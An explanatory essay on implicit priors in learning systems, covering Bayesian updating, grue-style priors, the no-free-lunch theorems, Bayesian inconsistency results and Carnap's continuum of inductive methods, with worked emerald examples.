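# The implicit priors of learning systems, and whether they learn from experience

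## What is a prior, and how can a learner have one that nobody wrote down?

A prior probability distribution, or prior, assigns a probability to each possibility before a given set of data arrives. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst states these probabilities at the outset and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A doctor who knows that one person in a thousand has a certain disease has a prior for whether her next patient has it before she orders any test.

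Many systems that learn from data have no such statement. The designer of a program that predicts the next word of a sentence may never have weighed one sentence against another, but the program's predictions still amount to a weighting, which anyone can work out by hand in simple cases. This weighting is the system's prior, and it determines what the system can learn. Under some priors experience changes the predictions, under others it changes nothing, and under others it moves them in the wrong direction.

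### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

Probability here means degree of belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person's degree of belief in a claim as a measure of their willingness to act on it. Degrees of belief obey the rules of probability: none is below 0, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities.

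The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A fair die has probability 1/6 of landing on six and 1/2 of landing on an even number, so the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. Under the learning rule called conditionalization, a person who learns B, and nothing more, should set her new probability for A to her old probability for A given B. Her new distribution is called the posterior.

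The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows with a very small example how much the prior decides. Someone is about to look at two emeralds, each of which is green (G) or blue (B). There are four possible sequences, and suppose that her prior is

P(GG) = 1/3, P(GB) = 1/6, P(BG) = 1/6, P(BB) = 1/3.

Before she looks, she gives the second emerald a probability of 1/2 of being green. If the first is green, only GG and GB remain, and the probability that the second is green rises to 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. If the first is blue, that probability falls to 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The four prior probabilities determine both answers. If the thirds and sixths were exchanged, a green first emerald would lower the probability of a second one to 1/3. Neth finds "something a bit alien" in this picture of learning, because a Bayesian settles how she will respond to every possible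 observation before she makes the first one.

Often the prior covers hypotheses about where the data come from. Suppose that the emeralds all come from one of two mines. In the north mine each stone has probability 3/4 of being green, in the south mine 1/4, and the colour of one stone has no bearing on the next. The two mines start with probability 1/2 each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, so a single green stone gives the north mine a likelihood of 3/4 and the south mine 1/4. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, combines the two ingredients:

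posterior of a hypothesis = (prior × likelihood) / (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

After one green stone, the north mine has a posterior probability of 3/4. The probability that the next stone is green is the average of the probability of green for each mine, weighted by the mines' posteriors: 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. A predictor that averages over hypotheses this way is called a mixture.

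### From a prediction rule to a prior, and back

A predictor is any rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after any finite sequence of outcomes. For example, a rule of thumb for emeralds might set the probability that the next stone is green at (g + 1)/(n + 2), where g is the number of green stones so far and n is the total number of stones so far. Someone could follow this rule without having heard of priors.

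Yet she has one. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that the rule gives to each outcome in turn:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₜ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The rule starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 after one green stone, which makes the probability of GG equal to 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and that of GB equal to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. These are the numbers of the two-emerald prior above. Three green stones in a row get 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give them. Division recovers the rule from the prior:

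p(next outcome is x | x₁ … xₜ) = P(x₁ … xₜ x) / P(x₁ … xₜ)

In the first sense, a predictor's "implicit prior" is the distribution over whole sequences that its one-step predictions determine. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018), a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of induction, sets out this correspondence and shows that it holds in full only for priors that give every finite sequence positive probability. Otherwise, recovering some of the predictions from the prior would require dividing by zero. The thesis's example is the "straight rule", which takes the observed frequency as the probability of the next outcome, or 1/2 before there are any observations. If stones are either green or blue, the rule gives green probability 1 after a single green stone. Multiplying the rule's predictions together therefore gives a prior with half its probability on "all green", half on "all blue",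 and none on any mixed sequence. After a green stone and then a blue one, the straight rule still gives green probability 1/2, but the probability calculated from the prior is 0/0, which is undefined.

The correspondence concerns only behaviour, so the predictor need not store the prior or carry out any step that resembles Bayes's theorem. Every predictor has a prior in this sense, so the claim that a system "has a prior" is not very informative. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cites an older, similar complaint against Bayesianism in general, that any conclusion can be presented after the fact as the result of a Bayesian inference. A claim about an implicit prior becomes informative when it identifies which sequences the prior favours.

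### Scoring a learner

To compare predictors one needs a score. The usual one for probabilities is logarithmic loss, or log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that then occurred:

loss at step t+1 = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An outcome that had probability 1 costs nothing, one that had probability 1/2 costs one bit, one that had 1/4 costs two, and one that had probability 0 costs infinitely much. The total loss L is the sum over all steps. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total has a very simple form:

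L_p(x₁ … xₛ) = −log P(x₁ … xₛ)

So a predictor's total loss on some data depends on one thing, the probability that its prior gave to those data. Regret is the extra total loss of one predictor, p, compared with another, q, on the same data:

R_p,q(x₁ … xₛ) = L_p(x₁ … xₛ) − L_q(x₁ … xₛ) = log [Q(x₁ … xₛ) / P(x₁ … xₛ)]

A rule that always predicts 1/2 has a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to all sequences of the same length. Its loss on any sequence of three observations is 3 bits. On GGG, the emerald rule of thumb has a loss of 2 bits, so its regret relative to the uniform rule is −1 bit. On GBG, the rule of thumb assigns a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, so its loss is about 3.58 bits and its regret is about +0.58. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable because the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1, so a prior that gives more to some sequences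 must give less to others.

"Learning from experience" can mean several things, and a system may do one of them without the others.

A prior is responsive if seeing an outcome makes that outcome more probable in future. For example, seeing a green stone makes further green stones more probable. A responsive prior can still lead to poor predictions.

A predictor is reliable for a class of sources if its probabilities converge to the true ones whichever source in the class produces the data. Convergence must have probability 1 under the source's own distribution, so it can fail on some data sequences if they together have probability 0.

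A predictor is optimal relative to a class of rivals if, on every sequence, its total loss exceeds each rival's by at most a fixed amount. This amount can depend on the rival but can't grow with the amount of data. The definition requires no assumption about where the data come from.

The two mines show how these standards differ. The mixture over both is responsive, and it is reliable for the class made up of the two mines. Sterkenburg states a general theorem that covers this case and applies to mixtures over any list of sources, even an infinite one. The mixture is also optimal relative to the two predictors that each assume a single mine. The north mine makes up half the mixture, so the mixture's prior gives every sequence at least half the probability that the north mine gives it. The mixture's loss is therefore at most one bit more than that of the north-mine predictor, however long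 the sequence. The same holds for the south mine.

If the stones come from a third mine, where half of them are green, neither of the mixture's hypotheses fits. Its posterior depends only on how many more green stones than blue ones have appeared. That surplus wanders up and down without limit, so the mixture is no longer reliable: its predictions keep swinging between values near 1/4 and values near 3/4 and never settle at 1/2. The one-bit guarantee still holds, but only relative to two hypotheses that both predict badly. A person who is certain of the north mine from the start fails in a different way. She is not responsive at all, since nothing she sees will ever change her predictions, but she is reliable for a class of one source because those predictions are exactly right if the stones do come from the north mine.

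### Machines that predict

A predictor that people can run must be a procedure that a machine could carry out. The standard definition of such a procedure comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a clerk does when calculating with pen and paper. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares, each of which holds a symbol. It is always in one of finitely many internal states, and a finite list of instructions specifies, for each state and symbol, what symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. When the machine reaches a special halting state, the contents of the tape are its output. Some machines never halt, and Turing proved that no machine can determine in every case which ones will. He also described a universal machine, which reads the instructions of any other machine from its tape and imitates it, much as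 an ordinary computer runs any program. The universal prior of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly programs can describe data, is built from a universal machine.

A neural network is a computable function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome on. The last layer might give a probability for each possible next word.

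The parameters usually start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. Gradient descent improves the predictions by adjusting the parameters. The training program measures the loss on some examples, calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower that loss, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with other examples, possibly millions of times. For a language model, the loss is normally the log loss defined above.

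For networks, "implicit prior" has two further senses. One is the prior over functions, which gives the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn parameters computes a given function. The other is the distribution of tasks that a model learns in training, which affects how it interprets new examples. The prior over sequences still applies, because a trained language model with fixed parameters is a predictor, and multiplying its word-by-word probabilities together gives a prior over whole texts.

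### Is there a right prior?

The most influential answer among Bayesian philosophers is that rationality does not pick out a single prior. This subjectivist view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of probability as degree of belief between the 1920s and the 1950s. On this view, rationality requires coherence, meaning that a person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not. By her own standards, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Coherence rules out such combinations of beliefs, but it does not favour the two-emerald prior above or the version with the thirds and sixths exchanged,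 since both are coherent.

Huttegger (2017), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, builds his account on the idea that learning rationally from experience means fitting new information consistently into one's old system of beliefs. It follows that an inductive conclusion, one that goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, is justified only relative to the prior it started from. Colin Howson, who defended a view of this kind in 2000, compared the prior to the premises of a deductive argument. Logic can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the person making the argument has to supply the premises. Howson also uses this to answer David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no reasoning can show, without circularity, that the future will resemble the past. On Howson's account, the prior has to include the assumption that it will, and in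 which respects.

de Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that the comparison with deduction fails. Conditionalization tells a person to change her beliefs as little as the new evidence allows, in other words to stay as close as she can to her prior. But why should she, if the prior is a mere prejudice? An instruction to remain faithful to certain beliefs already endorses them, so on this argument nobody can justify the updating rule while leaving the prior unjustified. There is a weaker reading of the rule, on which it only forbids the combination of this prior with some other posterior. That reading does not tell the person what to believe next, because she could comply by disowning the prior. Subjectivists must therefore either justify their priors after all or stop treating conditionalization as the logic of induction. de Canson points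 out that Ramsey himself never treated it as one. He thought it meaningless to ask whether initial degrees of belief were justified, and looked instead to habits of inference that mostly lead to true beliefs.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that updating can be rational whatever one starts from. Conclusions still depend on the prior, and if anything the objection makes that dependence more pressing. Sterkenburg notes the criticism but sets it aside because his argument requires only that no prior is adequate in all circumstances. He finds the same lesson in machine learning, where every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, meaning some preference among the generalisations that fit the data. Each such bias helps in some situations and misleads in others. For an actual learning system, he thinks the useful question is which kinds of data its assumptions suit.

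## Which priors never learn from experience?

Someone who knows nothing about two emeralds may want a prior that favours no possibility over another. There are several ways to build one, and they lead to different expectations about what comes next. Neth compares three of these ways.

The first prior gives each of the four sequences probability 1/4. The second gives probability 1/3 to each possible number of green stones (two, one or none). A single green stone can come first or second, so GB and BG each get half of that 1/3, or 1/6. The second prior is the two-emerald prior of the rule of thumb (g + 1)/(n + 2).

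The third prior uses "grue", a colour word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. In Neth's version, a stone is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue. Otherwise it is "bleen". GB then has two grue stones, BG has none, and GG and BB have one each. The third prior gives equal probability to each number of grue stones, so GB and BG get a third each and GG and BB get a sixth each, the reverse of the second prior.

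| Equal probability for each | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second stone green, after a green first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors initially give green a probability of 1/2. Seeing a green stone leaves that probability unchanged under the first prior, raises it under the second and lowers it under the third. Calling "grue" artificial does not justify preferring "green", because a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue and first, or bleen and second".

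### Equal weight for every sequence

The first prior is the uniform prior, and it fails to learn however many stones there are. Each sequence of n stones has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that the next stone is green, after any n stones whatever, is therefore

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ) = 1/2.

This calculation does not use the colours of the earlier stones, so after 99 green stones in a row, the hundredth still has probability 1/2 of being green. The uniform prior treats the stones' colours as independent tosses of a fair coin.

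A prior never learns from experience if it gives every possible sequence of observations the same probability. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) traces this point to George Boole, who in 1854 considered a bag in which each ball is as likely to be black as white, and wrote that past experience "does not in this case affect future experience". The logician Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in 1950 while looking for a prior that logic alone could supply. One candidate, which he called m† ("m-dagger"), gives the same probability to every "state description", a complete list that assigns each individual to one of r kinds. With two properties, being a raven and being black, there are four kinds. Li's *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?* shows that a description of n individuals has probability 1/rⁿ under m†, so the next individual belongs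 to any given kind with probability 1/r, whatever came before. After a million black ravens, the probability that the next raven is black is still 1/2. Carnap rejected m† in favour of a measure based on frequencies, because m† amounted to a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations".

The uniform prior treats all sequences as equally likely, and so strongly favors some frequencies over others. Most sequences of 100 stones are about half green, so the prior gives a probability of about 96% to between 40 and 60 of them being green. It gives "all green" a probability of about 8 in 10³¹, compared with 1/101 under the prior based on the number of green stones. For endless sequences, Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's observation that the uniform prior assigns probability 1 to the share of green stones settling at one half, and also to the sequence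 being one that no computer program could generate.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He summed them up by saying that all algorithms are equivalent on average. The theorems rest on the same fact about the uniform prior.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which an algorithm predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in three others, and three in the last. This is because, for any given algorithm, each of the eight patterns of right and wrong predictions matches exactly one history. The first prediction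 and whether it was right determine what the first breakfast was like, which determines the second prediction, and so on. If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of one half, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

The theorem is usually about classification, where an algorithm sees some labelled examples and then labels new ones. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The algorithm is given labels for whether six of the kinds taste good, and must predict the labels for the other two. Those two labels could turn out in four ways. Any pair of guesses is entirely right in one of them, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so the average error is again 1/2. Wolpert's general version allows the labels to be partly random, but it still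 scores algorithms only on cases they have not seen.

The equality also depends on how one scores the guesses. Under log loss, algorithms differ on average over all sequences, and the best is the one that always answers 1/2. It loses exactly 2 bits on every pair of emeralds. The rule of thumb loses about 2.08 bits on average, because it becomes more confident after seeing the first emerald, even though averaging over all sequences makes the colors like fair coin tosses, where past results don't help predict the next one.

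Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. Wolpert concluded from the theorem that the two methods do equally well on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject this reading of it. A uniform distribution over learning situations already assumes that the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, so no algorithm can learn from them. Wolpert argued in 1996 that this assumption was the natural one, because averaging over all possible priors also leaves every algorithm equal. But that average gives all priors equal weight, which also needs a justification. It is also unclear what these probabilities are. If they are someone's degrees of belief,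 they need a justification like any other prior. If they are physical chances, Wolpert would have to show that a random process generates the learning problems in the universe, and that it does so uniformly.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that the theorems use a uniform distribution only as a tool for comparing algorithms and do not advocate it. On his account, whatever the true distribution over problems is, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on "as many" problems as it loses on, weighted by the size of the win. This is correct as a count, but a count treats every problem alike, which is equivalent to giving every problem the same probability, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out about their own breakfast example. The count gives no reason to expect the two methods to do equally well on the next problem.

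A weaker claim holds even without a uniform distribution. For every algorithm that maps data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the breakfast example, there is a history in which all of an algorithm's guesses are wrong, and another algorithm guesses that whole history correctly. So no such algorithm can succeed wherever success is possible, which means that each one has an inductive bias.

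Even so, some methods are better justified than others, since many standard ones take a second input besides the data. In empirical risk minimisation, for example, the user supplies a set of candidate functions, and the method chooses the one with the fewest errors on the data. Under suitable conditions, this choice is provably close to the best in the set. Choosing the function with the most errors has no such guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the method is justified relative to the user's set of candidates, much as Howson held that a Bayesian conclusion is justified relative to the prior. This justification doesn't establish that the set suits the problem. Wolpert himself observes that scientists' trust in testing on new data must correspond to some implicit prior, which is hard to write down but which nobody disputes.

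### Learning in the wrong direction

The third emerald prior does respond to evidence, but it responds to a green stone by expecting blue. Philosophers call this counter-induction. A simple way to extend it to any number of stones is to reverse the rule of thumb and set the probability of green at (b + 1)/(n + 2), where b is the number of blue stones so far. The total log loss on ten stones shows what the reversal costs and where it pays:

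| Predictor | Ten green stones | Green and blue in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Rule of thumb | 3.5 bits | 11.4 bits |
| Reversed rule | 25.3 bits | 8.9 bits |

The reversed rule becomes more confident of blue each time it is wrong on the green stones, but it does better than the other two on the alternating stones. Counter-induction is sometimes correct. For example, a player who draws a red card from a small pack and does not put it back should expect the next card to be black. Neth interprets the grue prior for two stones in a similar way, as the prior of a person who draws both stones from an urn and is 2/3 confident that it holds one of each colour.

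With more stones, "grue" produces a subtler failure than the reversed rule. A stone is grue if it is among the first 100 and green, or comes later and is blue. Applying the rule of thumb to grue stones instead of green ones gives the same predictions as the ordinary rule after each of the first 99 stones. After 100 green stones, the next is grue with probability 101/102, so the predictor gives blue a probability of about 99%. If the stones stay green, it takes another 100 for the probability of green to return to 1/2. The switch could come after any number of stones, so good predictions so far do not show that a learner's prior has no such switch.

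### No probability for the truth

Under conditionalization, a hypothesis that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, however strongly the evidence points to it. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the result is always 0.

A dogmatic prior is the extreme case. If someone gives probability 1 to "all emeralds are green", a blue emerald has probability 0, and her conditional probabilities are undefined after she sees one. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that such predictors "go into a coma".

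Regularity, the requirement that every finite sequence have positive probability, ensures that a learner always has a next prediction, but not that she learns from experience. The uniform prior is regular, yet a person who holds it is certain that the stones come from a mine where exactly half are green. She gives every other mine probability 0, so no sequence of stones can change her mind about the mine.

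So she should also spread her probability over the mines. This is enough for her to learn the truth from repeated observations with finitely many possible outcomes, such as coin tosses or rolls of a die. Suppose each toss has the same unknown chance of heads, and her prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true chance, however narrow. Then, with probability 1, her posterior will concentrate on the true chance.

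### Weight everywhere, and still the wrong answer

With infinitely many possible outcomes, that guarantee disappears. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, in effect studied a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He built priors that give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a false one as the rolls accumulate. In one case, the true distribution is geometric, so each face's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous face's. Its parameter is 1/4, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman explains that any finite number of rolls gives information about only finitely many faces, so the prior has to supply the rest. Strong enough prior beliefs about the high numbers can outweigh what the rolls show about the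 low ones.

Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, answered with an example much closer to statistical practice. A scientist measures a fixed quantity repeatedly. Each measurement is the true value plus an error, and errors above and below the true value are equally likely. She knows neither the true value nor how the errors are distributed, so she needs a prior for both. She uses a bell curve centred on 0 for the true value and a Dirichlet prior for the error distribution. A Dirichlet prior is a standard device that spreads probability around an initial guess at the distribution while giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of every alternative. Her initial guess is the Cauchy curve, which resembles a bell curve but makes very large errors much more common.

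Diaconis and Freedman show that her estimate of the true value is a blend of two simpler estimates. One is the estimate she would have made if she had assumed from the start that the errors followed the Cauchy curve exactly. For certain error distributions, this estimate dominates as measurements accumulate, and the flexibility she built into her prior has no effect on the answer.

It remains to find errors for which the Cauchy assumption misleads. Suppose that the true value is 0 and that every measurement comes out close to either +2 or −2, equally often. Under the Cauchy curve, an error of size e has a likelihood proportional to 1/(1 + e²). Take one measurement of +2 and one of −2:

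- If the true value is 0, both errors have size 2, and the likelihood of the pair is proportional to 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25.
- If the true value is √3, or about 1.73, the errors have sizes 0.27 and 3.73, and the likelihood is proportional to 1/1.07 × 1/14.93, which is 1/16.

The Cauchy curve makes one tiny error and one big one more probable than two medium ones, so each pair of measurements favours the wrong value by a factor of 25/16. After 100 pairs, the factor exceeds 10¹⁹. By symmetry, −1.73 and +1.73 fit the pairs equally well, so which one is favoured depends on whether more measurements have fallen near +2 or near −2. A single extra measurement on one side shifts the odds by a factor of about 14. As with the two mines, the surplus keeps switching sides as more measurements arrive, so the estimate keeps jumping between the two wrong values. The plain average of the measurements, by contrast,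 converges to the true value, 0.

Diaconis and Freedman's full counterexample replaces the two points with a smooth distribution that has three humps, the highest at 0. The failure needs an unusual error distribution like this one. If the true distribution has one peak and falls steadily on both sides, the same prior leads to the right answer.

Joseph Doob showed in the 1940s that, under very general conditions, a prior gives total probability 0 to the truths for which it fails. Someone who believes her prior is therefore certain that she will not meet one of them. But a set that has probability 0 under one prior can have a high probability under another, and Freedman proved that the prior fails for most combinations of a prior and a truth on the endless die, in a topological sense of "most". Diaconis and Freedman give more weight to a practical point. Nobody has exact opinions about infinitely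 many quantities, so statisticians fill in the details of a prior for mathematical convenience. In problems with many unknowns, those details can matter so much that "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

They also describe partial remedies. Some families of priors for the endless die converge to the truth whatever it is. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983) found in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that mixing such a prior with a single extra hypothesis can destroy this property. A statistician can also test a prior before using it by inventing data, computing the posterior and asking whether she would accept the result. If the scientist had invented measurements near +2 and −2, she would have seen her estimate jump around and could have changed her prior.

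### Is it irrational to have a prior that cannot learn?

The uniform prior is coherent, so the subjectivist cannot object to it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew once went further and argued that rationality requires it of anyone who has no evidence. He judged degrees of belief by their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth, and recommended the extremely cautious rule of choosing the prior whose worst possible result is least bad. If inaccuracy is measured by log loss, the uniform prior on two emeralds loses 2 bits whatever their colours. The prior based on the number of green stones loses about 1.6 bits if the colours match and 2.6 if they differ. Its worst case is therefore worse, and the rule favours the uniform prior.

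In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objected that a person who follows this advice can never learn from experience, so if learning should be possible, rationality can't require extreme caution. Pettigrew had also considered a less cautious rule, which scores each prior by a weighted average of its worst and best results. According to Myrvold, that rule allows some learning, but not the kind one would expect. Under log loss, with equal weight on the worst and best cases, the rule recommends giving one of the four emerald sequences probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If the favoured sequence is GG, a green first stone raises the probability that the second is green to 3/4, but after a blue first stone that probability is 1/2. The rule also gives no reason to favour GG over GB.

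Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, concedes part of the objection. In his newer theory, rational people may differ in how much risk of inaccuracy they accept, and so may start from different priors. The uniform prior is permitted but no longer compulsory. He holds that we must also permit the scepticism about induction that comes with it, "however little we like the consequences".

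This answers Myrvold's original complaint, because rationality no longer requires anyone never to learn. It also means that a person who sees 99 green emeralds and still thinks the next is as likely to be blue as green has broken no rule of rationality. Anyone who wants to call her irrational needs a further principle. The principle that "a rational prior must make learning possible" is too weak to give the judgments most people want, because the grue prior satisfies it.

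## How did Carnap build priors that learn, and what do they miss?

In the appendix to *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap replaced m† with m*, a measure that still assigns equal weights, but to a different set of possibilities. A state description lists which kind each individual belongs to, while a "structure description" gives only the number of individuals of each kind. The measure m* divides the probability equally among the structure descriptions, then divides each one's share equally among the state descriptions that fit it.

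The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through a case with four individuals and one property, which has 16 state descriptions and five structure descriptions. For four emeralds the measures are:

| Green stones out of four | State descriptions | m* of the structure | m* of each state description | m† of each state description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
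| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

After three green stones, only GGGG (prior probability 1/5) and GGGB (1/20) remain possible, so the fourth stone is green with probability 4/5. Few state descriptions fit a uniform structure, so each gets a large share of that structure's probability, and m* therefore assigns more probability to uniform sequences.

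For two colours, m* is the earlier prior based on the number of green stones, and its predictions follow the rule of thumb (g + 1)/(n + 2). This is called Laplace's rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace notoriously applied it to 1,826,213 recorded sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one on the next. For k kinds, Li derives the general form (nᵢ + 1)/(n + k), where nᵢ is the number of individuals of kind i among the n observed so far. After a million black ravens, m* gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that the next raven is black.

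Carnap defended the second division on the grounds that "logic should not discriminate between the individuals". Evidence that stones a and b are green, for example, bears the same logical relation to "c is green" as to "d is green". He had no comparable argument for giving the structures equal weight. It was the simplest choice, and he expected that someone might find a better one.

### The continuum of inductive methods

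Two years later Carnap placed m* and m† in a single family, which he called the continuum of inductive methods. Each member has a parameter λ (lambda), a number from 0 upwards, and predicts kind i with probability

p(next is i) = (nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

p(next is i) = [n/(n + λ)] × (nᵢ/n) + [λ/(n + λ)] × (1/k)

The first term contains the observed frequency and the second contains 1/k, the probability before any observations. λ acts like a number of imaginary observations, shared equally among the kinds, and the real observations have to outweigh them. For two colours:

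| λ | Before any stones | After 1 green | After 10 greens | After 1,000 greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight rule) | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| infinite (m†) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ = k = 2, if all ten observed cases are green, the probability that the next is green is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, Carnap objected to the straight rule because whenever all the observed cases agree, however few they are, it gives probability 1 to the next case agreeing too.

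If λ is positive and finite, the predictions converge to whatever value the observed frequency settles on. Such a rule is therefore reliable for every source that gives each kind a fixed chance and makes each draw independently. It is not quite optimal compared with the predictors that assume one fixed chance, because its regret can grow with the data, though only slowly. For Laplace's rule with two colours, the regret relative to the best of those predictors is at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n stones, which is about 7 bits for 100 stones and 20 for a million.

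Which λ does better depends on the data. On ten green stones, λ = 2 loses 3.5 bits and λ = 20 loses 7.8. On ten stones that alternate in colour, λ = 2 loses 11.4 bits and λ = 20 loses 10.3. Carnap knew this was unavoidable, and wrote in the preface to his 1950 book that for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some state descriptions.

### Where the formula comes from

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson found the formula before Carnap, in a paper published posthumously in 1932. Carnap had read and taken notes on an earlier passage in which Johnson introduced one of the two main assumptions, but had forgotten it by the late 1940s. *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) filled the gaps in Johnson's proof.

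The first assumption is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence depends on how often each kind occurs and not on the order. The second is Johnson's sufficientness postulate, which makes the probability that the next individual is of kind i depend only on nᵢ and n, and not on how the other observations divide among the other kinds. The proof also requires every finite sequence to have positive probability.

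Suppose that stones can be green, blue or red, and take two samples of the same size that differ only in that the second has one more green stone and one fewer blue. By the sufficientness postulate, red has the same probability after both. The three probabilities sum to 1, so whatever green gains, blue loses:

f_green(g + 1) − f_green(g) = f_blue(b) − f_blue(b − 1)

Here f_green(g) is the probability of green after g green stones in a sample of this size, and likewise for blue. Now vary b while keeping g fixed, and let red stones make up the difference. The left side does not change, so the right side cannot change either. Each extra stone of a colour must therefore raise that colour's probability by a constant amount s, and the prediction is a straight line, fᵢ(nᵢ) = aᵢ + s × nᵢ. Write cᵢ for aᵢ/s and C for the sum of these constants. Because the predictions sum to 1, s must equal 1/(n +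 C), which gives

fᵢ(nᵢ) = (nᵢ + cᵢ) / (n + C).

So far this holds for one sample size at a time. Exchangeability makes the constants the same at every n, because "green, then blue" must be as probable as "blue, then green" for the next two stones. If the colours also start out equally probable, each cᵢ is λ/k and C is λ.

We can't divide by s if it is 0. The stones are then independent and nobody learns anything from them, which is the case of infinite λ. The slope can also be negative, but only if the sequence must end. For example, someone who draws without replacement from an urn of five green and five blue stones must stop after ten draws. Their probabilities follow the formula with both constants equal to −5, so after one green stone, the probability that the next is green is (1 − 5)/(1 − 10) = 4/9.

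The argument needs at least three kinds. With only green and blue, g and n already determine b, so the sufficientness postulate adds nothing to exchangeability, and Zabell has to assume the straight line instead of deriving it.

### What exchangeability assumes about the world

The subjectivist Bruno de Finetti reached the same formula from another direction. His representation theorem says that a prior over endless sequences of two outcomes is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of coins with fixed biases. If p is the unknown chance of green, then a particular sequence of g green and b blue stones has probability

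P(sequence) = ∫ pᵍ (1 − p)ᵇ dμ(p),

where μ is a prior over the possible values of p. The two mines are a small example, with μ giving half its probability to p = 3/4 and half to p = 1/4. A person with an exchangeable prior behaves as if all the stones came from one mine whose proportion of green she does not know, even if she has never thought about mines.

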